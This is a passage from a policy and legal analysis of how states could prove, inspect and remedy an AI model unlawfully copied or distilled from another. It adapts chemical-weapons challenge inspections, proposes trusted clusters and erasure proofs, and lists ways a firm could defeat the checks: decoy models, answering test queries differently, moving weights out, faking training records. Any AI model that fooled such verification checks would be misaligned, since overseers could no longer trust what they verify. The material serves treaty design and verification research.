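A match does not always show how the firm obtained what it used. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes a mark that is planted in a model's weights and can be detected from text alone. On average, the method identified 92.5% of marked text at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 80% after the marked model was distilled into another. The mark's persistence is useful to an owner, but it means that a positive result could indicate either stolen weights or distillation. Comparing the weights can usually settle which it was, but not whether an employee or a hacker took the file, or whether both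 developers legitimately started from the same published model.

A shared third source is the hardest explanation to exclude in the distillation variant. T's customers publish some of its answers on websites, in code and in open datasets. If the firm collected that material along with the rest of the public internet, S could have learned T's habits without the firm opening an account. Under the draft treaty article suggested earlier, this would not be a breach.

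The examiner could use the logs to test whether public text explains S's similarity to T. T's developer would supply answers that it sent only to the suspicious accounts, and answers to similar questions that it never sent to anyone. If S predicts the first group much better than the second, public text is a poor explanation. The examiner would first have to show that the comparison works on models whose history is known, and search the web to check that nobody had published the supposedly private answers.

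## Challenge inspection of model weights

So far, anyone has been able to download Model S. Suppose instead that the firm in State B keeps the weights private and sells only S's answers, through an API. State B denies that S descends from T. State A cannot compare the two models' weights, which would be the strongest test, and the firm could interfere with any test that State A runs through the API. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a dishonest provider might recognise test questions, or the internet addresses they come from, and answer them differently. If State A alleges distillation, it also needs the firm's training records, which an API does not reveal.

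No treaty gives a state the right to inspect another state's AI models. The best template is the challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets one party request a short-notice inspection on another's territory.

### The chemical weapons clock

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable. The last column shows how a treaty on AI models might adapt it.

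| Step | Chemical weapons treaty | An inspection of S |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the point of entry | The same, if the firm must preserve its files from that moment |
| Stopping a request | 12 hours, by three-quarters of the Council | The same |
| Watching exits | The inspected state starts logging vehicles within 12 hours of the team's arrival | Network traffic, logged from the moment of notice |
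| Perimeter | Proposed within 24 hours of arrival; transport within 36; then up to 72 hours of talks at the site | A list of machines, storage and accounts |
| Access | Within 108 hours of arrival; about 27 at most declared facilities | Within 24 hours |
| Length | 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more | 84 hours on site, with longer tests elsewhere |
| Final report | Within 30 days of the inspection | The same for copied weights; longer for distillation |

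Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Executive Council can stop a request for a challenge inspection only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. If a state abused its right to request an inspection, the Council also considers afterwards whether that state should bear some of the cost.

If every step takes as long as the treaty allows, five days pass between notice and access. That delay may be tolerable for a chemical plant, where the equipment is heavy and residues are hard to remove. But if S has a trillion weights stored in two bytes each, it takes up two terabytes, and a 100-gigabit connection can send it abroad in under three minutes. The treaty's exit checks cover vehicles but exempt people on foot, who could carry S out on a pocket-sized drive.

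The rules on managed access also need changing. They let the inspected state cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a breach. Logging off the computers would end an inspection of a model. The treaty also lets the state restrict the analysis of a sample to testing for certain chemicals, so inspectors learn whether the factory has nerve agent but not what else it makes. This measure suits models very well. An inspection of S should likewise establish whether S descends from T and reveal as little else as possible.

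### Why no state has used it

No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). None appears to have done so since. States have preferred to ask for missions arranged case by case, in countries including Syria, Iraq and Ukraine.

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the record of an expert workshop, lists three factors that affect whether a government requests a challenge inspection: the politics of accusing another state, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear of a retaliatory inspection. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaching the convention but had never requested a challenge inspection there.

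An inspection that finds nothing can also hurt the accuser. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) quotes a former US official, Laura Holgate, who worried that a mission that found nothing would help Russia discredit the OPCW. The article argues that the risk is worth taking and that Washington missed an excellent opportunity at Syria's Barzah research centre, which American missiles destroyed in April 2018.

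Lack of use has left practical gaps. Of the treaty's 193 parties, 51 had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies inspectors could use. In the fictional case that Tucker's workshop discussed, the OPCW needed to send 30 inspectors, but the two airlines serving the country each had only ten seats per flight.

An AI treaty should require practice inspections, perhaps one a year in each member state, on models whose ancestry the organisers know. The first real request would then be less of a diplomatic shock. British trial inspections of government sites showed that no building is too sensitive for some form of access, which is encouraging for hosts. Inspectors in those trials also became suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful.

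### Special inspections and the draft AI agreement

The International Atomic Energy Agency can ask for a special inspection when a state's own information and routine visits are not enough. Because the agency makes the request, no rival state has to. Scher and colleagues note that intelligence from member states led to the agency's 1993 request to North Korea. Within weeks of refusing, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

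The agency was more hesitant with Syria. Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in September 2007, and Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building before it admitted inspectors in June 2008. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium. Syria refused further visits to the site. The agency's board found Syria in breach in 2011, but the agency never formally demanded a special inspection.

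A deleted file may leave no such particles. An AI treaty should therefore make it a breach to refuse access or destroy records after notice, whatever S turns out to be. It should also let the technical body request an inspection itself, which would spare State A some of the political difficulty of requesting one.

The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues has an inspection article modelled on the chemical weapons treaty. Once the agreement's Council has approved an inspection by consensus, the host must grant access within 24 hours, a clear improvement on the five days possible under the chemical weapons treaty. In the meantime, officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site, but the article does not mention network cables, which could also carry the weights out. Both the requesting and the inspected state must approve the inspectors, and no party has to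 accept more than 20 inspections a year.

The draft entitles the United States and China to everything the technical body holds, which is a serious problem for model weights. If the body brought back a copy of a Chinese model, the United States would be entitled to it. The body that inspects S should therefore never hold either model.

### The request and the freeze

State A's request should name S and the service that sells it, the data centres where State A thinks S runs, and the test State A wants. It should identify T by the hash that State A registered earlier. It also needs grounds beyond S's good performance, such as the employee's access records together with a suspicious result from an API test.

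When the notice arrives, State B must order the firm to preserve all copies of S, the versions it saved during training, and its logs. Within a few hours, the firm hands over a hash of each file so that it can't later swap files unnoticed.

The firm should not have to shut S down while it waits. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips can be used to answer questions but not to take part in a large training run spread over several sites. The same limit could keep the firm from moving S elsewhere. A limit of one megabit per second still allows about 30,000 tokens a second, enough for some 600 customers at 50 tokens a second each. Sending out the whole two-terabyte file of weights at that rate would take about six months, and a version compressed to a quarter of the size would take about six weeks. A large service would need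 a higher limit, which would shorten those times in proportion.

### Checking that the file is the model customers use

A dishonest firm could hand over an innocent model and keep running S elsewhere. Guarding against this requires collecting S's answers before the firm knows about the inspection. The technical body could do so through ordinary customer accounts, using a setting that makes the model always choose its most likely next token. The treaty should expressly allow this. Otherwise the inspectors would be getting answers through disguised accounts, as State A complains of in the distillation variant.

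The inspectors later run the model in the firm's file on each question and part of the recorded answer, and check whether the token it ranks as most likely to come next is the one the service produced. Even with the right file, the tokens will occasionally differ, because different chips round numbers differently.

Suppose the right file matches 99% of the time and a good decoy matches 90% of the time. If the inspectors check one token from each of 1,000 answers, they should see about 990 matches from the right file and 900 from the decoy. With a pass mark of 960, the decoy would have to score more than six standard deviations above its average to pass. The actual rates would have to come from trials, including some with the most dangerous kind of decoy, a new model that the firm has trained to imitate S.

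### Comparing two secret models

Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that two parties that distrust each other jointly secure. The inspecting side supplies and operates the machines, so it knows that they run the agreed test. The inspected side controls the room. It searches people as they leave, blocks cables and radio signals, and checks that only the agreed result gets out.

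Their arrangement mainly protects the inspected side's models, data and code. In this dispute State A has an equally valuable secret, and it will not want to carry T into a building that State B controls. The cluster should therefore be in a third country, with guards from both sides. The procedure could run as follows:

1. State A and State B each bring their own model on an encrypted drive. The inspectors check T against its registered hash and S against the hash from the freeze.
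2. Both sides read the test program beforehand. Nobody can change it once the models are in the room.
3. The test runs twice, on machines from two different suppliers, and the results must agree. A hidden flaw in one machine would then be less likely to decide the case.
4. The program releases the result, and both sides watch the inspectors destroy every storage device that has held the models in readable form.

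The parties should choose the test that exposes the least of their models' weights. The training-order test, for example, needs no copy of T. If the examiners must compare weights, a few layers from each model may be enough, and nobody can run either model with only those layers.

### What leaves the room

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information about S's file, which contains 16 trillion bits. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspected party can accept secret test questions more easily if the output is only "pass" or "fail". But 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility among a million, so State A should get only one test, or a short list that both sides have agreed on.

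A tribunal needs more than a bare "yes", however, because what a match proves depends on its strength. The program could instead use two bits to report one of four bands: no match, weak, strong or overwhelming. The parties must fix the boundaries between the bands in advance.

The losing side will want to appeal. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW keeps the sensitive details of an inspection in a protected appendix to the report. For S, the technical body should keep the hashes, the test program and a log of what happened. State A and State B would each store their own sealed drive and have to produce it for a retest. A state whose drive was missing or no longer matched its hash would risk an adverse inference.

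### How an inspection could fail

*Weights moved before the freeze.* The firm may send S abroad as soon as it hears a rumour of the request. A large transfer should appear in the network logs, and missing logs would be suspicious. It helps to keep the request secret until notice is given, and to have a standing requirement to keep traffic logs. If the firm does get a copy out, the inspectors can still test the one left behind. Finding the other copies is much harder, and matters more when somebody has to verify that S has been deleted.

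The firm might serve the public with a second, legitimate model and run S only for the army. The recorded answers would then match the legitimate model perfectly. Staff interviews and chip records might reveal the deception, but the monitoring methods that Baker and colleagues study are for activities that use thousands of chips for months, so running one model for a few customers could go unnoticed.

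After the accusation, the firm might fine-tune S heavily or prune it to obscure its descent. The altered file would reproduce the old answers less well, and the chips' activity logs should show the extra training. Weight comparisons have also worked after extensive fine-tuning. Hosting companies could make this tactic riskier by registering a hash of every large model they serve, perhaps once a month.

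*Missing training records* would hurt State A most in the distillation variant. The firm may say that it deleted the records to save space, or supply false ones. Inspectors can test what it supplies by taking a saved version of S, repeating a short stretch of training with the declared data, and checking whether they get the next saved version. Suppose the records divide the run into 10,000 stretches and the firm has concealed T's answers in 100 of them. Repeating 50 stretches at random would catch at least one false record about 39% of the time, and repeating 300 would do so 95% of the time.

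That work would take too long for an inspection. If S took 3×10²⁶ operations to train, as T did, a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, each doing 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could repeat only 0.04% of the run in 84 hours. Repeating the 300 stretches would take the cluster almost nine months. Inspectors should concentrate on the final stages, where developers normally add this kind of data, but Baker and colleagues warn that a firm might still construct records that pass.

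Interviews are cheaper and need no new technology. Inspectors could question the engineers separately about where the training data came from. A firm that had trained S on T's answers would have to trust everyone who worked on the data to keep quiet, and many people can work on a model (OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4). Interviews may become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people know how a model was made.

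Inspectors might spy on the state they inspect. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to intercept military communications. In State B, signs of spying might include an unexplained device or an inspector's interest in unrelated projects. An AI treaty should copy the chemical weapons treaty's rule that excludes nationals of both disputing states from the inspection team. State B should also supply or scan any equipment the inspectors use on site.

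State A may request an inspection to learn how S works rather than where it came from. Likely signs of this are a request that names a data centre but no model, a test unrelated to descent, or repeated requests with little new evidence. Limiting each request to one suspect model and one named parent would remove much of the incentive, as would charging State A for the firm's costs if the Council later finds abuse.

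### What exists and what somebody still has to build

Hashing is routine, and researchers have tested weight comparisons on published models. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used Confidential Computing to carry out confidential safety tests. This security feature of some chips lets only approved programs use encrypted data, so the parties can hide their data from each other.

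Confidential Computing is not yet secure enough to replace a guarded room. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of Confidential Computing and related technology. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, though they say physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

The trusted cluster is still a proposal. Baker and colleagues list it as something yet to be built, and no pair of rival governments appears to have announced one since. A cluster for comparing two files should be much easier to build than their system for monitoring whole data centres, because it needs only a few machines and one agreed program. State A and State B could probably build one within a year or two if they wanted to, and try it first on models that neither considers secret. Disputes over distillation would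 have to wait until there is an accepted test for it.

### When the weights are public

If the firm publishes S, as in the original example, State A can compare it with T at home, and State B cannot hide the weights. Outside experts can repeat the test if T's developer gives them controlled access to T. Inspectors would go to State B only for training records, account details and other logs, which would matter most in the distillation variant. They might also check that the firm's online service runs the published file.

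Kimi K3 is such a case, so an American request would concern Moonshot's training records. But Anthropic holds equally important evidence, and the Chinese government could reasonably demand an inspection in the United States on the same terms. The US government should ask American developers whether they would accept such inspections before proposing a right of inspection.

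## Remedies for an unlawful derivative

If State A proves that Model S derives from T and that State B is responsible, it will probably first demand that S be deleted. Deletion could restore most of State A's position if the firm has kept the weights private. Once outsiders have copies, State A will have to settle for compensation and the removal of S from services State B has authority over.

### What each forum can order

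The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applies the general law of state responsibility. Under Article 30 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), State B must stop a continuing breach and, if circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not happen again. For S, such an assurance might be a law against opening accounts with false credentials.

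State B must also repair the injury by restoring the earlier situation (restitution), paying for the damage (compensation) or acknowledging the wrong (satisfaction). The leading case is *Chorzów Factory* (1928), in which Poland had taken over a German-owned nitrate factory. The ICJ's predecessor held that the state at fault must restore such a business or, "if this be not possible", pay its value.

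State A should rely on the duty to stop the breach (cessation) wherever it can, because that duty, unlike restitution, has no proportionality limit. If a treaty forbids hosting derivatives, State B breaches it for as long as S stays on servers in its territory, and State B cannot object that taking S down would burden it more than it would benefit State A.

WTO remedies cover only future conduct. If State A showed that State B's courts had no power to stop the publication of T's secrets, State B would have to change its procedural law, but S would stay online and T's developer would receive nothing. If State B failed to change the law in time, State A could ask for permission to withhold trade benefits equivalent to the continuing harm, normally by raising tariffs. After the United States lost the case over its ban on remote gambling, Antigua instead won permission to stop protecting up to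 $21 million a year of American intellectual property. State B might request something similar if State A lost a case over a ban on S, which could reduce the protection of State A's AI developers' intellectual property.

Investment tribunals mostly award money, and they would award it to the maker of S, not to State A. A treaty organization could suspend State B's rights, but that would matter to State B only if membership were valuable. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members access to AI infrastructure. Losing that access would hurt State B much more than losing a vote, which was most of what Syria lost at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

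### What restitution would mean for Model S

Before the wrong, T's developer had a secret model and S did not exist. Several orders could bring the parties closer to that position.

| Order | If the firm copied T's weights | If the firm distilled T |
|---|---|---|
| Delete S | Removes what the firm took and a little of its own work | Also destroys the firm's engineering and computing investment |
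| Return to a version saved before the firm used T | Impossible, because S began as T | Removes T's contribution and keeps the rest |
| Give S to T's developer | Returns the developer's own model with some changes | Gives the developer work that it never owned |
| License S | Turns the theft into a sale | Puts a price on answers the developer would not sell for training |
| Withdraw S from service | Stops the use without destroying anything | The same |

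Deletion is the natural remedy for copied weights. For a distilled model, returning to an earlier version seems fairer, provided the firm kept one and an examiner can confirm its date. The firm could then repeat the last stage of training with other data. Transferring a distilled model to the injured state is hard to justify. The International Law Commission warns that some kinds of restitution could give the injured state more than it would have had if the other state had met its obligations.

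A licence is a form of compensation, which an injured state may usually choose instead of restitution. Withdrawal is the most useful interim order because State B can reverse it if S turns out to be independent.

Under Article 32, State B cannot refuse to act merely because its own law protects the firm's property. Political or administrative difficulty does not make restitution impossible.

### Published weights and later models

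Publication is a much better excuse for not making restitution, because Article 35 does not require restitution that is "materially impossible" and nobody can recall a file from thousands of private computers. In the closest precedent that the International Law Commission discusses, a dispute over forests in Central Rhodopia, the arbitrator refused to order the forests' return, partly because their condition had changed and third parties had acquired rights in them.

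The exception excuses State B only from what it cannot do. State B would still have to delete its agencies' copies, make the firm delete its own, and remove S from commercial servers in its territory. This would make S harder to find and end official updates, but anyone who already had the weights could keep using them. State A would therefore benefit most from a court order before publication. The ICJ can issue binding interim orders within weeks, and a court in State B might act within days if T's developer discovers the theft in time.

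Other companies will also have built on S. The draft treaty article suggested earlier covers fine-tuned versions of a copied T but not models that others innocently trained on S's answers. T's abilities could still spread through those models, but extending the article to every later generation would expose much of the industry to deletion orders over conduct it knew nothing about.

Good faith should matter for users too. The International Law Commission asks whether a third party knew of the claim when it acquired its rights. A hospital in State C that installed S on the day of its release has a stronger case for keeping it than a cloud company that added S after an independent lineage test found a match. An ICJ judgment would bind neither State C nor the hospital, so State A would need State C's cooperation.

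Just Security recommends that American sanctions on Chinese developers include wind-down periods and general licences, which are standing permissions for specified dealings. State C could likewise forbid new installations of S immediately and give existing users six months to switch.

### Orders to destroy models

The best precedents for deletion come from American consumer protection. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces them to 2019, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete data it had harvested from Facebook users under false pretences. The company had trained algorithms on this data to target advertisements, and the order also covered any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part," from the data.

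Similar orders followed:

- *Everalbum (2021)* ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC required it to delete the models and algorithms it had built from those pictures.
- *WW and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022)* collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper consent. They had to destroy any models they had developed with the data.
- *Rite Aid (2024)*, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition that wrongly identified customers as criminals. The FTC made it delete the images and the resulting algorithms, and also direct third parties to delete theirs.

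The Rite Aid order is the most relevant to a published model because it was meant to reach copies held by others. But it bound only Rite Aid, which had to pass on the instruction. An order against the maker of S could likewise require the firm to notify every company it knows is using the weights, but those companies would not have to comply.

These orders are weaker precedents than they look because the companies agreed to them. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel note that the FTC can often obtain remedies in a settlement that a court might not order. The FTC also has not always asked for deletion. In 2023 it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings, but it let the company keep its existing models and restricted only future training.

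No court had ruled on the remedy when Wilf-Townsend wrote, and none appears to have ordered the destruction of a large language model since. *The New York Times* has asked for destruction in its copyright suit against OpenAI. xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI might have tested the remedy, but Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge dismissed the suit without leave to amend. xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used secrets from former xAI employees.

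Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a model can be an unlawful copy. A London judge held that Stability AI's image generator was not one, because its weights do not store the pictures used in training. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs, because the models could reproduce them. Both were first-instance decisions, and neither court ordered anyone to destroy a model. A renamed copy of T's file is plainly a copy, so the disagreement matters mainly for distillation.

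### When the tainted share is small

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful data is enough to require deleting the whole model. He uses Shakespeare's complete works to illustrate the problem. They come to about 1.18 million tokens, and GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion, so they would make up about 0.000009% of the total. If using them had been unlawful, the FTC's wording would still require OpenAI to delete GPT-4.

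State B would make the same argument about a distilled S. Suppose the firm collected 5 million of T's answers, averaging 2,000 tokens each, and trained S on 20 trillion tokens. T's answers would make up 10 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the total. This figure probably understates their importance, because a small set of good answers used late in training can greatly improve a model's reasoning. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a small part of the data may be unusually valuable.

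An examiner could measure the contribution of T's answers more directly. Suppose S scored 52% on a hard mathematics test before the last stage of training, which used T's answers, and 70% afterwards. The examiner repeats that stage with answers from a published model instead, and the score reaches 64%. T's answers then account for 6 of the 18 points, and the firm could have gained the other 12 lawfully. On those figures, it seems fair to order the firm to redo the last stage, but not to destroy S.

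Wilf-Townsend would have courts consider the defendant's culpability, the hardship to each side and to others, and whether a narrower remedy would work. A firm that opened thousands of false accounts deserves less leniency than one that unknowingly bought a tainted dataset.

International law protects the respondent less than Wilf-Townsend's approach does. Article 35 excludes restitution only where the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit, and the International Law Commission gives preference to the injured state when the balance is unclear. An order to delete a renamed copy of T would easily pass that test, but an order to delete a distilled S might not.

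Some deletion orders resemble product recalls, and for these the tainted share is irrelevant. According to a review in Jotwell, Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* distinguishes them from orders based on unlawful training data. The Rite Aid case had elements of both, since the commission also objected to how the company used the software. If S gives dangerous help with cyberattacks, State A could ask for a recall on that ground, but it would then have to prove the danger, and its claim would no longer depend on where S came from.

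### How much compensation

The amount depends mostly on what the tribunal measures. The figures below are invented, except for the 3×10²⁶ operations assumed earlier for training T.

*The developer's lost profit.* In the year after S appears, T's developer sells $200 million less than it otherwise would have. Experts attribute 40% of the shortfall to S and the rest to other rivals. The developer keeps half of its revenue after running costs, so S has reduced its profit by $40 million. A distilled S would have existed without T, but it would have been less capable. If the difference in capability explains a quarter of the loss, the figure falls to $10 million.

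A firm that copied T and spent $7 million adapting it has saved about $410 million in development costs, not counting salaries and failed experiments. Training T takes about 208 million chip-hours on chips that each perform 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which costs about $417 million at $2 an hour.

The saving from distillation depends on what the firm would have done instead. The firm paid $250,000 for T's answers, at $25 per million tokens. Buying 5 million answers from specialists at $20 per answer would have cost $100 million. Generating 10 billion tokens with a published model at $1 per million would have cost $10,000, so the firm saved nothing if that model's answers were good enough.

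A *reasonable licence fee* would be a share of the $300 million that both sides would have expected S to earn over its commercial life. A 25% royalty for the weights would be $75 million, and a 5% royalty for permission to train on the answers would be $15 million. These rates are the least certain numbers in the example, because a developer that forbids such training has not set a price for it.

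| Measure | Copied weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's lost profit | $40 million | $10 million |
| Firm's saved cost | $410 million | Nothing to about $100 million |
| Licence fee | $75 million | $15 million |

For copied weights, the highest compensation figure is about ten times the lowest. The ICJ would probably start from the lowest, because compensation under Article 36 covers the injured side's loss and is not meant to punish. American trade-secret law allows a court to add the defendant's unjust gains to the owner's loss, as long as it counts nothing twice. State A should therefore specify how compensation is measured if it negotiates a special tribunal.

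State B could contest even the $40 million. The International Law Commission notes that tribunals are reluctant to award speculative profits and usually look for contracts or an established history of dealings. State A could rely on T's past sales, but probably not on forecasts for T's successor. State A also cannot recover losses that its side could reasonably have avoided. If T's developer spotted the false accounts in March and left them open until June to gather evidence, State B would ask the tribunal to deduct the harm done in those months.

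If State B only failed to stop the firm, it might still owe the full amount. Britain recovered its whole claim of £843,947 in *Corfu Channel*, although Albania had not laid the mines. But in the *Bosnian Genocide* case the ICJ awarded no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted it. The Court treated its declaration that Serbia had broken the law as sufficient satisfaction. To avoid the same result, State A should show that State B's regulator had the list of accounts and the power to act on it before the firm finished S.

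### Countermeasures

If State B will not comply, State A may consider countermeasures, which are acts that would normally breach its own obligations to State B. The International Law Commission (2001) distinguishes these from retorsion, which covers unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as cutting voluntary aid. Many sanctions on a distilling firm are retorsion. For example, State A needs no special justification to refuse to sell chips to the maker of S, unless it has promised State B not to restrict that trade.

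Where a sanction does break a promise, Articles 49 to 54 set conditions:

- *State B must have committed a prior breach.* The firm's false accounts are not enough, so a sanctions listing based only on the firm's conduct does not qualify.
- *State A must give notice.* It has to ask State B to comply, announce what it will do and offer to negotiate. It may act sooner if delay would defeat its rights, for example by temporarily freezing assets that State B could move.
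- *The response must be proportionate.* In 1978 arbitrators let the United States suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles after France had stopped Pan Am from switching aircraft in London. The American measure cost more, but the arbitrators also weighed the principle at stake. The ICJ later rejected Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.
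- *State A should be able to undo the measure as far as possible.* It can unfreeze a bank account. It cannot undo the publication of a State B company's secret weights.

Countermeasures must not involve force, so they could not justify the strikes on data centres that the draft AI agreement allows. State A must end its countermeasures when State B complies, and suspend them if the breach has stopped and the case is before a tribunal that can make binding decisions.

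Countermeasures are also a poor defence for trade sanctions. WTO members must obtain authorization before they retaliate for a breach of WTO rules, and using trade measures to enforce another treaty is risky too. Mexico taxed soft drinks made with any sweetener other than cane sugar, which hurt American-owned producers of corn syrup, and argued that it was trying to make the United States comply with the North American Free Trade Agreement. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that defence in 2006. American companies also sued Mexico over the tax, and two of the three investment tribunals held that a countermeasure against the United States could not remove the investors' own rights. State A could therefore freeze the assets of the firm's local subsidiary without breaching its obligations to State B, and still owe the firm compensation.

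### If the accusation is wrong

A state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so "at its own risk", as the International Law Commission puts it. If State A suspends a treaty benefit and a tribunal later finds that the firm trained S independently, State A has broken the treaty and owes reparation, even if its mistake was honest.

The earlier probabilities for a distillation test show how large that risk can be. Suppose State A suspends a benefit worth $20 million after a positive result from a test with a 2% false-positive rate. If the other evidence had suggested a 10% chance of distillation, the result raises it to 85%, and State A's expected liability is 15% of $20 million, or $3 million. If the other evidence had suggested only a 1% chance, the result raises it to 34%, and the expected liability is about $13 million, more than the $10 million that State A hoped to recover.

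State A does not run this risk with retorsion, because a lawful embargo stays lawful even if the reason for it was false. But the embargo still harms a firm that did nothing wrong, and that firm may have only State A's courts to turn to. A careful government would promise in advance to lift the embargo and publish a correction if an independent examiner cleared the model.

The United States would do better to defend any sanctions on Moonshot as retorsion or security measures than as countermeasures. It has not shown that China broke an obligation, and it does not accept that states have a binding duty to stop private cyber operations. China threatened countermeasures of its own in September. Unless it limited itself to retorsion, it would likewise have to identify an obligation to China that the American sanctions had broken.

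## Verifying that weights have been deleted

Suppose a tribunal orders the firm in State B to delete Model S, whose weights the firm has kept private, and the firm later says it has complied. Inspectors can confirm that a particular drive no longer contains S, but they cannot rule out copies elsewhere, because copying the weights takes minutes and leaves the original unchanged. State A can therefore get strong evidence about the devices it knows of, but only indirect evidence about any others.

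### How little space a model takes

A model's size in bytes is its number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. HotHardware reports that Micron now sells a 245.76-terabyte solid-state drive, which holds far more than a model with a trillion weights takes up.

| Precision | Bytes per weight | Size of a trillion weights | Copies on one such drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB | 61 |
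| 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB | 122 |
| 8-bit | 1 | 1 TB | 245 |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 491 |

The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights in a four-bit format. That comes to about 1.4 TB, so the drive could hold 175 copies.

Random sampling is a poor way to look for a single hidden copy. If the firm owns 2,000 drives and inspectors search 100 of them, they have a 5% chance of picking the drive that holds the copy. Even then they may not recognise S, because an encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted file.

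### Filling a drive with random data

The best-developed test for a single device is the proof of secure erasure. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, designed it for cheap sensors that an owner may need to clear of malicious software from a distance. The basic version has three steps:

1. The verifier sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold.
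2. A small program in the device's read-only memory writes them over everything else.
3. The device sends all the bits back, and the verifier compares them with the originals.

Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that keeps *b* bits of its old contents has no room for *b* bits of the new random data. It must guess the missing bits, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵇ. A device that kept even 100 bits would almost certainly fail the check, unless it could store the missing data somewhere else.

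In a shorter version, the device returns only a message authentication code, a short value that it calculates from the data with a key, instead of returning all the data. The key is the last random bits to arrive, so the device must store all the rest before it can start calculating the code. An ordinary hash would not work, because the device could update it as the data came in and discard each piece.

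At the speeds HotHardware gives for the Micron drive, filling it would take about 23 hours and reading it back about 5. Spot checks can replace the full reading. A four-bit copy of S would take up 0.2% of the drive, so if the firm failed to overwrite it, each randomly chosen block has a 0.2% chance of being part of it. Checking *t* blocks finds some of the copy with probability 1 − 0.998ᵗ, which reaches 99% at about 2,300 blocks.

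The test was designed for much simpler devices, and several of its assumptions are doubtful here. Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has altered the hardware, since software cannot reliably detect such changes. A solid-state drive also contains more memory than it reports, so that it can replace worn cells. This reserve is often several percent of the drive's capacity, and S needs only 0.2%.

The device must also have no outside help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) points out that a device can easily defeat such a test if another machine works out the answers for it. The paper proposes requesting random blocks one at a time and timing each answer. This exposes a distant helper but not necessarily one in the next rack, because even a helper 10 kilometres away adds only a tenth of a millisecond over optical fibre. Inspectors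 who have the drive can avoid the problem by connecting it to their own computer.

Some versions also leave too much of the memory unchecked. In Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, an example with 71 timed questions guarantees that the device has erased 90% of its memory. That is useful for a sensor, but a tenth of the Micron drive could hold 12 copies of S at 16 bits. The largest device in the study had 440 kilobytes of memory, so the protocols may not work unchanged in a data centre.

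In a proof of space, a related technique, a computer shows that it has set aside a certain amount of storage. The verifier sends a short seed instead of terabytes of random data, and the computer expands it into a large table that would take a long time to recalculate on demand. But according to Bursuc and colleagues, existing proofs of space leave too large a gap between the memory they fill and the memory the device has. A computer with 245 TB of storage can prove that it has set aside 200 TB and still keep S in the other 45 TB.

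### Destroying drives and keys

If inspectors can reach a drive, it is simpler to shred it. They would match its serial number against the list of files and machines from the challenge inspection, watch the shredding, and check that the shredder had broken up the memory chips as well as the casing. The firm loses some hardware, but S may have been on only a few dozen drives. An erasure proof makes more sense for equipment the firm needs back, but it does not rule out forensic recovery, which Gil-Pons and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

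Destroying an encryption key can make every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including backups that nobody has located, but only if nobody has kept a copy of the key. A 256-bit key is 64 characters long written out in hexadecimal, so an engineer could keep it on a slip of paper. The firm also had to decrypt S to run it, and anyone with sufficient access could have saved the decrypted version. Hao, Clarke and Zorzo (2014), in *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability*, point out that deletion programs normally report only success or failure, which the user has to take on trust even when the program runs inside a security chip.

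Destroying the key is therefore convincing only for copies that the firm never controlled alone. The sealed copy of S from an inspection could meet this condition if the inspectors encrypted it and gave each state half of the key. Neither state could then open the copy by itself, and either could make it permanently unreadable by destroying its half.

### What the chips can report

S may also remain in the working memory of the chips that ran it. Cutting the power clears that memory, which is the easiest solution if the firm can spare the machines for an hour. For a cluster that must stay on, Baker and colleagues suggest uploading enough random data to fill most of its memory, then asking for the data back.

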